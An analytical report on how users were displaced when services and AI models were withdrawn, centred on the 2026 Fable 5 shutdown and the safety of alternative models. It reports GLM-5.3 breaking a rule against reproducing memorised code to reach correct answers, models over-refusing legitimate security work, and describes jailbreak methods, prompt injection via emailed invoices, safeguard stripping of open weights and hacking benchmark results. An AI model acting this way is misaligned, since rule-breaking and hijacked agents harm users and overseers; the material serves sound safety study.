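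By May 2022, 286 of the 10,000 most popular sites were blocking Russian visitors, according to Lantern's summary of a study presented at a security conference in 2023. That was about 3%, compared with 8.5% in Cuba a year later. Russia's lower figure is consistent with companies giving up small markets more readily than large ones. But the embargo on Cuba was much broader than the sanctions on Russia, and some companies may have blocked Russians in protest or for fear of cyberattacks.

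These figures show which sites refused Russians, but reliable figures on what Russians used instead are much harder to find. A Russian company that lost its accounting software could buy a domestic product, use an unlicensed copy, or reach the old service through a foreign subsidiary. If the program was installed on its own computers, the company could also keep using it without updates.

Even good sales or download figures would be hard to interpret. The Russian government was pushing its agencies to buy domestic software before the war, so a local supplier's growth would partly reflect that policy. The government also blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022, which would have given Russians a reason to install VPNs even if Western companies had stayed. To estimate a displacement rate, researchers would have to ask the same firms what they used before and after their suppliers left.

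The effect on security is equally uncertain. Russian firms that kept running old copies without updates probably became easier to attack, because those copies kept flaws that the makers later fixed for other customers. A domestic cloud service might be better maintained than an old copy, but easier for the Russian state to search. Whether firms were less safe overall depends on how many made each choice and who was likely to attack them.

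### Which services came back quickly?

In Syria, companies responded differently to the same change in US law. A US general licence issued in May 2025 let technology companies serve Syrians, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. After the US also relaxed export controls, GitHub announced that it was reopening private and paid features and expected accounts to have them within a week. Apple's App Store was available again by late September, according to The New Arab's *Apple products, App Store return to Syria amid US sanctions easing* (2025).

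Fedora, a free operating system sponsored by the American company Red Hat, did not unblock Syria until 2026. Fedora Magazine's *Mrhbaan Syria! Fedora now available in Syria* reports that the Fedora team reviewed the ban after Congress repealed the Caesar Act in December 2025, and then spent months consulting lawyers. Opening the firewall itself "took seconds", according to a quotation in LWN's *Fedora now available in Syria*. The repeal may have reassured the team, but it also led them to realize that their policy might be out of date, so Syrians may have stayed blocked for months because nobody had checked.

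The hosting company Vercel also reopened to Syrians. A staff member confirmed this in reply to *Request to Reconsider Geo-Blocking of Syria*, a post by a user named Khattab asking for access. A similar post on GitLab's forum, *Request to Restore Full GitLab Access for Users in Syria*, complained that restrictions remained months after the sanctions had ended.

A company seems most likely to block a whole country when the rule is based on location, the users bring in little money, and blocking takes only one setting. Separating lawful services from unlawful ones takes more work, but GitHub did it in 2019, perhaps because its business depends on programmers everywhere contributing to the same projects.

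How quickly a service is restored seems to depend on whether someone has a strong reason to push for it. Nayara, which had lawyers, a contract and a court with power over Microsoft's Indian business, waited two days. Adobe waited about three weeks for its licence, while GitHub worked for more than two years to get its licence for Iran. Adobe's request was probably easier to grant because it wanted to serve ordinary people under an order aimed at a government, whereas GitHub needed an exception to a broad embargo. Cubans who wanted to read a free biology paper had no contract to enforce, and the website lost no revenue by ignoring them.

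These comparisons rest on a few cases, and the best-known are probably unusual. Nayara's two-day outage became international news because of the lawsuit. A small firm in Damascus that lost its software and quietly gave up would not appear in these accounts.

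## Where do users go when an AI model is withdrawn?

Use of Chinese AI models had been rising since the winter and rose sharply in June. Several news outlets reported that month that the order against Anthropic had sent users to these models, but the public figures suggest that the order caused only a small part of the June increase.

### The possible moves

Users who lost Fable 5 could most easily switch to Opus 4.8, which subscribers could select in the same app. They could also open an account with an American rival such as OpenAI or Google, or switch to an open-weight model. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Few people have a computer that can run a large one, so most rent one from a hosting company. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many American firms use Chinese models through such hosts,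 which keeps their data in the United States.

Unofficial resellers buy access to a closed model and resell it to people the developer won't serve. They could not supply Fable 5 in late June because Anthropic had stopped running the model for the public. Anyone selling "Fable 5" that week was presumably supplying something else under that name.

Finally, a user could wait or do the work without AI. Waiting was quite attractive in June because few companies had built anything on Fable 5, which had been available for less than four days. The research firm Forrester made this point, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, an article on a personal website.

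### What OpenRouter's figures measure

Almost all the public evidence on these moves comes from OpenRouter, an American marketplace through which programmers can use more than 400 AI models with one account. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains that a buyer changes models by editing one string of text, and pays the developer's listed price plus a small fee. The platform's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. (A token is a small piece of text, the unit in which companies count and bill the use of a model.)

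*KeyPooling* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenRouter handled only about 2% of the world's tokens in May 2026. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) warns that its figures don't describe the whole market or the use of developers' own APIs. They would miss a lawyer who used Fable 5 in Anthropic's app on 11 June and Opus 4.8 in the same app a week later. They would also miss someone who downloaded an open-weight model, a gap that *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, notes for small models in particular. The study also found that programming had grown to more than half of the platform's tokens by late 2025.

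OpenRouter users can switch models more easily than almost anyone else, so if the order moved people to Chinese models, the shift should be larger on OpenRouter than in the market as a whole.

Counting tokens also exaggerates how many users switch to a cheaper model. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) gives the price of a million output tokens as $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Suppose 100 people each spend $50 a week on Fable 5's output, and five of them switch to V4 Pro without changing their budget. Those five now get about 72 million tokens a week and the other 95 get 95 million, so DeepSeek has 5% of the users but 43% of the tokens. This is an extreme case, because most people would not spend the whole saving on more tokens, but the bias is always in the same direction. According to *One year of OpenRouter*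 (Codesota, 2026), Anthropic had 12.3% of the tokens in April and an estimated 46.3% of the spending.

### Did the order send users to Chinese models?

The best-known figures come from an article by the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, republished by KrASIA as *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than double the number at the end of May. This was 78% more than American models handled, which implies an American total of about 14 trillion. Nikkei wrote that the administration's new willingness to intervene had raised the risk of sudden shutdowns and led more companies to adopt Chinese models. The headline refers to American firms, but the token figures seem to cover OpenRouter users worldwide.

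*Quantitative Analysis* breaks the month into weeks. It uses daily data from OpenRouter and counts only prompt tokens, the text that users send to a model. The table combines the figures for some companies.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total prompt tokens | 24 trillion | 29 trillion | 32 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
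| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai (the GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Anthropic launched and withdrew Fable 5 in the second of these weeks. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter on 16 June. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 points Anthropic lost after its launch week.

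The launch week is a poor baseline because many people were trying Fable 5 for the first time. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share was only 1.5 points lower by the end of June. Its traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion because the whole platform was growing. If it had kept its 19.1% share, it would have had 6.1 trillion, and the 0.5 trillion difference is about a quarter of GLM's traffic in the last week of June. Using the launch-week share instead makes the shortfall about 1 trillion, roughly half of GLM's traffic. So even if every missing Anthropic token went to GLM, about half or more of GLM's use came from somewhere else.

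Much of GLM's gain probably came from other Chinese models. The combined share of DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent fell by nearly 8 points over the month, more than GLM gained. OpenAI's traffic grew by about three quarters between the first and last weeks, from 0.8 trillion tokens to 1.4 trillion, while the Chinese companies' traffic grew by about a third. Some of Fable 5's users may have gone to OpenAI, which attracted much less comment.

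The daily figures are even less consistent with a rush from Fable 5 to GLM. The older GLM-5.1 had averaged about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. On the Saturday, Sunday and Monday after the shutdown, it handled 42, 36 and 50 billion. GLM traffic jumped to 262 billion on the Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 was released, and to 600 billion on the Wednesday. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.2 much better than the loss of Fable 5, although some programmers may have needed a weekend to choose a replacement.

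### Can the two sets of figures be reconciled?

The weekly table lists GLM at 0% for early June, although GLM-5.1's 63 billion tokens a day would have been nearly 2% of the total. The later GLM percentages match the daily figures for GLM-5.2 alone, so the row seems to omit GLM-5.1. GLM's true gain was therefore between 5 and 6 percentage points.

The shares of the eight companies listed also add up to almost exactly 100% in the first two weeks, which leaves no room for other developers on OpenRouter, such as xAI, Nvidia, Moonshot and Alibaba. Nikkei put DeepSeek's share for June at 19%, while the table implies about 25%. Both figures could be right if the table's totals omit about a quarter of the platform's traffic. The true total for the last week would then be about 42 trillion tokens, enough to cover Nikkei's 25 trillion for Chinese models and 14 trillion for American ones. Nikkei may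 also have counted the models' answers in addition to the prompts, but answers are usually much shorter, so this would explain little of the gap.

The two sources disagree mainly about the starting point. Nikkei compared the end of June with the end of May, when Chinese models handled less than 12.5 trillion tokens a week. The five Chinese companies in the table already had 16 trillion in the week of 2–8 June, and adding the developers missing from the table, in the same proportion as at the end of June, gives about 19 trillion. On that rough estimate, half of the increase Nikkei reported came before Anthropic released Fable 5. The five companies' traffic then grew by 22% in the week of the launch and the order, by 10% the following week, and not at all the week after that. If the order had caused the surge, growth should have sped up after 12 June.

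### A shift that began in the winter

Chinese models were popular on OpenRouter months before the order. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) is dated 25 February. HumanProgress quotes separate CNBC figures for American companies. Chinese models' share of those companies' tokens averaged 11% over the year to early February, then stayed above 30% every week and reached 46%.

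Price explains a lot of this. An OpenRouter employee said Chinese open-weight models were 60% to 90% cheaper, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange in Nikkei's article, moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote on 27 June that this and other steps had nearly halved its AI spending. He was explaining how Coinbase had saved money, not how it had responded to the shutdown. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, describes developers moving their easier tasks from expensive frontier models to cheap open ones, which is a different decision from replacing Fable 5 on a hard task.

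The trend continued after Fable 5 came back. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 58% of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter by mid-July, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* put the share at 60% in August.

The order may have damaged companies' trust in American models so much that they kept leaving even after Lutnick lifted the controls. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music startup, told AFP that losing Fable 5 had made him see open models as an alternative. The AFP report, which Asharq Al-Awsat published as *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge*, also quotes a software executive who says no large company now buys from only one AI developer. Z.ai also used the shutdown in its advertising. According to Gordon, it said frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Some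 of GLM-5.2's early users may have tried it for that reason.

Customers seem to have wanted a good model at a low price, and for much of the year Chinese companies had offered more of those than companies from any other country. By mid-September, the most used model on OpenRouter was GPT-5.6 Luna, the small, cheap model that OpenAI had held back in June at the US government's request. Customers who were avoiding American models because US officials might cut them off are unlikely to have chosen that one.

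The order may still have moved some users to Chinese models. OpenRouter could check by comparing accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar accounts that used only Opus 4.8. If the Fable 5 accounts moved to Chinese models noticeably faster over the following fortnight, the order probably caused the difference. Nobody has published such a comparison. Comparing countries won't work because Anthropic switched the model off everywhere at once.

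### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT is a much better natural experiment because people in neighbouring countries kept access throughout. The country's data protection authority announced the block on Friday 31 March over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access four weeks later.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used public GitHub records to follow more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared output from Monday to Thursday before Italy's ban with output from Monday to Thursday after it, then compared the change in Italy with the change in the other three countries. If output had fallen equally in all four countries, for example because Easter was coming, this method would not have attributed the fall to the ban.

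The ban had no clear effect on Italian programmers' overall output. On an average day, about 23% of them did some productive work in public projects, and the estimated change was less than one percentage point. The only clear decline for the whole group was in closing issues, the bug reports and requests attached to a project. The daily chance that a programmer closed one fell by about 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, or roughly a third.

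Less experienced programmers did slightly more work after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them code with faults they could not recognise. That may well have been true of the 2023 model, but Fable 5 is far better at programming, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of losing it.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found that Italian programmers became about 50% less likely to publish a new software release in the first two working days, then recovered. The drop applied only to programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and three other measures of their activity showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaced this version, so the 50% figure should not be used.

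In a later study, *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) argued that four days is too short to judge software work, which moves through cycles of design, coding and testing. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ban to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, reviews and discussions of other people's code increased by 9.6%.

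Both results can be right. A programmer can finish this week's task without ChatGPT, but small delays add up over a month. The longer period also gives other differences between the countries more time to affect the result. Still, a loss of about 6% suggests that the programmers found no perfect substitute, or that many did not look for one.

Many Italians tried to keep using ChatGPT. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs were an estimated 52 percentage points higher on Google's index than they would have been without it. The increase averaged 21 points over the week. The number of people using bridges, unlisted entry points to the Tor network, which hides users' locations, rose by about 9%. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures on VPN use. They also point out that many employers forbid such tools.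 Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs or other AI models could have distorted their results, and concluded that any effect was small.

A VPN could not have restored access to Fable 5, because Anthropic shut the model down in every country. If the company had blocked only users abroad, many of them would probably have disguised their location to keep using it, as the Italians tried to. The complete shutdown prevented this but left every user to find another model or go without.

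### Countries that AI companies never served

OpenAI and Anthropic have long refused customers in China, Russia and some other countries, so researchers can study how people respond to a block that lasts for years. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) looked for ChatGPT's writing style in the abstracts of scientific papers, since early versions overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of older abstracts, then trained a program to tell the polished ones from the originals.

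By August 2023, about 12.6% of new papers showed signs of ChatGPT use, and this use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI did not allow it. More than 80% of the papers from those countries came from China. The gap appeared before any major Chinese chatbot was available to the Chinese public, so it is hard to attribute to domestic rivals.

Scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it was blocked, even when Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. They made this comparison because Chinese researchers often have to write in English as a foreign language, which gives them a stronger reason to use ChatGPT. The block surely didn't make scientists want ChatGPT more, and use might have been higher without it, but it clearly failed to keep them from using it.

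Some of these scientists buy access from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial services, which it calls shadow APIs, in the code behind 187 research papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where AI companies restrict access. A shadow API typically holds its own account with the AI company, passes customers' requests through it and charges for the answers. The researchers could not verify the identity of the individuals who ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the end of the study.

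A buyer can't easily tell which model is answering. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three of the services, using questions that different models answer in characteristic ways. Eleven didn't match the model the seller named. On a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers from the official model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API counted for identical requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. The sample was not random, and different answers don't prove that a reseller swapped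 the model, since the reseller could instead have changed the instructions or settings. When the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later, 7 of 35 results had changed.

Resellers make displacement hard to measure. A scientist in Shanghai may believe she is still using OpenAI's model despite the company's block, when her reseller has switched her to another company's model without telling her. A survey would count her as an OpenAI user, even though OpenAI might have no record of her.

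### Did Fable 5's users come back?

No public figures show how many people who used Fable 5 before 12 June used it again in July, and the terms of its return would make such figures hard to interpret. When the model returned, Anthropic at first let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. The original offer was also temporary, and included Fable 5 in paid subscriptions for only two weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. Many subscribers would therefore have stopped using it around 23 June, when the two weeks ran out, even without Lutnick's letter to the company.

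Anthropic's revenue suggests that customers did not leave in large numbers. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion between July and September, about 47% more than in the previous quarter, when revenue had grown by about 144%. These percentages imply that quarterly revenue rose by about $6.8 billion in the spring and $5.4 billion in the summer.

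Customers' loss of confidence in June might partly explain the slowdown, but few companies could keep more than doubling their revenue every three months, and cheap rivals were spreading at the same time. Revenue also covers all of Anthropic's models, so a company that moved its spending from Fable 5 to Opus would not change the total.

### Governments' plans for their own models

Foreign politicians reacted to the shutdown before its effects showed in token counts. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected responses from across Europe within four days. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, as infrastructure that a foreign owner can shut off. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to share computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and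 the UK.

The European Commission had proposed the main European plan on 3 June, before the order. It was a package of laws on chips, cloud computing and AI, meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission put the total investment at about €422 billion over a decade but had not settled who would pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". The shutdown gave the package's supporters a new argument, but they would have wanted most of it anyway.

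Asian governments had already been promoting domestic models. Gordon describes a South Korean state competition to develop models in Korean, and quotes a Korean startup founder calling AI a "strategic national asset". Japan instead suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. That would replace one American supplier with another, and the Commerce Department could send OpenAI the same kind of letter.

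Building a competitive model takes years and a lot of money. Many European politicians hope the French company Mistral will build one. Its models were behind the American ones, and in June it was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, questioned whether catching up was worth the cost if the gap in ability was only a few percentage points. She preferred smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries.

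If a ministry that never used Fable 5 chooses Mistral because of the June order, the choice doesn't count towards the displacement rate, because the order didn't block any of the ministry's existing use. Such choices could still matter more than the ones that are counted. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Axios that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers to develop. A government that has spent billions on its own model is unlikely to abandon it because the US has restored access to an American one.

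### Washington turns to the Chinese models

By the summer, American officials had also begun to worry about the models American companies were adopting. According to eWeek, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction foreign models built with stolen American technology.

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies in the report. The chairs found that firms were choosing these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work, which is also the best explanation of the OpenRouter figures. They called the practice a security risk and warned that removing the models later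 would take years.

They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models. If the government did only the first, federal contractors would depend more on closed American models and have fewer alternatives if the Commerce Department restricted one of those again.

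## Are the alternatives less safe, and when does displacement cancel the gain?

Moving users from Fable 5 to another model does harm only if the other model is more dangerous. A model can be more dangerous in several ways:

- It helps with harmful requests that Fable 5 would refuse.
- Outsiders can hijack it while it is working for an honest user.
- Its maker can't watch for misuse or withdraw it.
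- It is better at the harmful task itself.

Open-weight models mostly do worse than Fable 5 on refusals and oversight, but in June they were also much weaker at hacking. A criminal may get less help from a weak model that refuses nothing than from a strong one whose safeguards occasionally fail.

### Will it help with a harmful request?

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the shutdown, and journalists credited it with winning over Fable 5's users, so it is the obvious model to start with. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that also tested Anthropic's new safeguards, finished examining it on 8 July. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, as someone who wanted to avoid oversight would.

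CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious hacking requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 was far more helpful when a request looked like ordinary technical work. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack the browser. CAISI looked for refusals by GLM-5.2 in 10 of these tasks, each lasting up to 300 messages, and found none. So an attacker may only need to leave out the malicious purpose. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon getting past the model's refusals with very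 simple cover stories.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions far more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much they would help someone trying to make a weapon.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI got similar results. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Such refusals should hinder criminals, but they would presumably also block a hospital's security team that asked Opus 4.7 for the same help.

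A model can also refuse every harmful request made directly and still have almost no working safeguards. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused all their harmful requests when asked directly, but complied 98% to 100% of the time when they used simple jailbreaks. One of the jailbreaks was already public and had worked on DeepSeek's previous model.

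Some American models have weak safeguards too. FAR.AI, the Berkeley research nonprofit that ran the DeepSeek test, later compared four closed models. It broke known jailbreaks into parts and had software recombine them into new attacks. It then estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

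So a user could switch from Fable 5 to another big American company's model and end up with much weaker safeguards. FAR.AI published these results in late July, and Google and xAI may have fixed the weaknesses since. The dollar figures also depend on FAR.AI's own software, and they measure how hard a model is to jailbreak, not how much damage it could do once jailbroken.

Users who fell back on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 moved to models with stronger safeguards than CAISI found in GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the public versions of both models, with the companies' filters on, and both answered sensitive biology questions much less often than GLM-5.2. For these users, the order mainly meant using a less capable model.

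### Can outsiders take control of it?

Most users don't make harmful requests, so the model's refusals do little to protect them. They face a different danger when they use the model as an agent, which carries out tasks by itself. Suppose an accountant's agent opens an emailed invoice with hidden instructions to send her clients' bank details to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it has been hijacked, even though the accountant did nothing wrong.

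GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well. None of the published attacks that CAISI planted in emails, calendar entries and documents succeeded against it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. An accountant who switched from Opus 4.8 to GLM-5.2 would probably take on some extra risk, but far less than you might expect from the results on refusals. She would be worse off with the other open-weight models in the test.

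Its successor, GLM-5.3, has shown a different weakness. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular told the model not to reproduce code it had memorised, but it repeatedly did so anyway to reach the right answer. An agent that breaks a rule to finish a task can hurt an honest user even when there is no attacker. A company that tells such an agent not to touch the live customer database, for instance, needs to know how often it will obey.

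### Can anyone watch it or take it back?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to ban attackers and repair failed safeguards.

The chairs of the House Homeland Security and China committees wrote in a November report on Chinese models that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing power (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). FAR.AI's figures for finding a jailbreak are in the same range. But a jailbreak of a closed model may stop working as soon as the company notices it, while an open-weight model without refusals will work for as long as the attacker keeps the file.

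Where the model runs determines how much oversight a displaced user escapes. A hosting company can keep logs and close accounts if it chooses to, so a startup that runs GLM-5.2 on an American cloud is much easier to monitor than a ransomware gang with its own server. The host can't stop a banned customer from moving to a careless host or buying hardware, however. Token counts for Chinese models don't distinguish between these two cases.

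Z.ai took more precautions with GLM-5.3, which it announced in August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and at first gave the model only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons. The safeguards included screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work, but someone running the weights privately can leave both out.

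The refusals trained into the model weren't strong either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if open-weight models look dangerous. But Irregular, which is not an AI developer, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios and it refused none of them, so the general finding seems right.

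### How good are these models at hacking?

ExploitBench scores how far a model gets with each flaw, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic announced in April. CAISI ran these tests on the American models with the companies' external filters off, so the scores measure the models' capabilities rather than what the public could get from them.

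Newer open-weight models have done better. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), and eWeek reported Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
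| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai, in eWeek |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai, in eWeek |

Small differences in this table mean little, because testers set up the benchmark differently. GLM-5.2 got 24% when the two governments tested it alongside Kimi K3.

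A score of 32% also doesn't mean that Kimi K3 is 41% as dangerous as Mythos 5. The most serious result on ExploitBench is an exploit that runs the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it for 20 on average. Its partial successes would have been useless to an attacker who needed to break in through Chrome. Writing convincing phishing emails doesn't require an exploit, and GLM-5.2 would probably suit an attacker who wants them as well as Fable 5 would.

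UK AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. UK AISI has less confidence in the network result because it comes from fewer tests.

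Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 in the same network, reaching step 17 on average rather than step 11. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. An attacker could make up for some of this difference by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and repeated failures in a real company's network might well attract attention.

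By September, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview on at least one measure. In Anthropic's tests, it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference small enough to be chance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The House committee chairs concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in hacking. These results suggest a gap of about five months, which is not much shorter than six and is within UK AISI's range.

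GLM-5.3 was still well behind the models that Lutnick's letter covered. In a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-building tasks, against 247 for Mythos 5. In Irregular's scenarios, which require a model to plan and carry out a long attack, it completed three out of 13. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it trailed the leading closed ones. Irregular also found that code recalled from memory had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined in a separate flaw-finding test, and it has seen the same thing in closed models. Scores on well-known public software may therefore exaggerate how well a model would do on a company's private code.

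There is much less evidence of damage outside the laboratory. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. But a month is short, and attackers don't usually announce which model they used, so the lack of reports proves little. The House committee cites an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in late September and early October, reportedly with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use Chinese open-weight models, but they may never have considered a closed one, so it doesn't show that access restrictions led them to that choice.

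### When does displacement cancel the gain?

Call the expected harm from each blocked use h0, the displacement rate d, and the expected harm from each use that moves h1. Without the restriction, every 100 uses do 100 × h0 of harm. With it, only the share that moved does any, which comes to 100 × d × h1. The restriction reduces harm only if

d × h1 < h0

If half the blocked uses move to an alternative, that alternative has to be more than twice as harmful per use for the restriction to increase total harm. If a tenth move, it has to be more than ten times as harmful. Critics of the June order often showed only that the alternative was less safe. That proves a restriction increased total harm only if all the blocked uses moved.

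Users usually move to several alternatives, and h1 is the average over all of them. Suppose half of Fable 5's blocked uses move to equally safe models and another tenth move to an open-weight model. Uses of the equally safe models still cause half the original harm, so the gain disappears if the open-weight model is five times as harmful per use as Fable 5. If only that tenth had moved, the open-weight model would have to be ten times as harmful.

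A single average hides too much, however, because a bookkeeper, a criminal hacker and a hospital's security team lose different things when access is restricted. The following example uses invented numbers, only to show how the answer depends on them.

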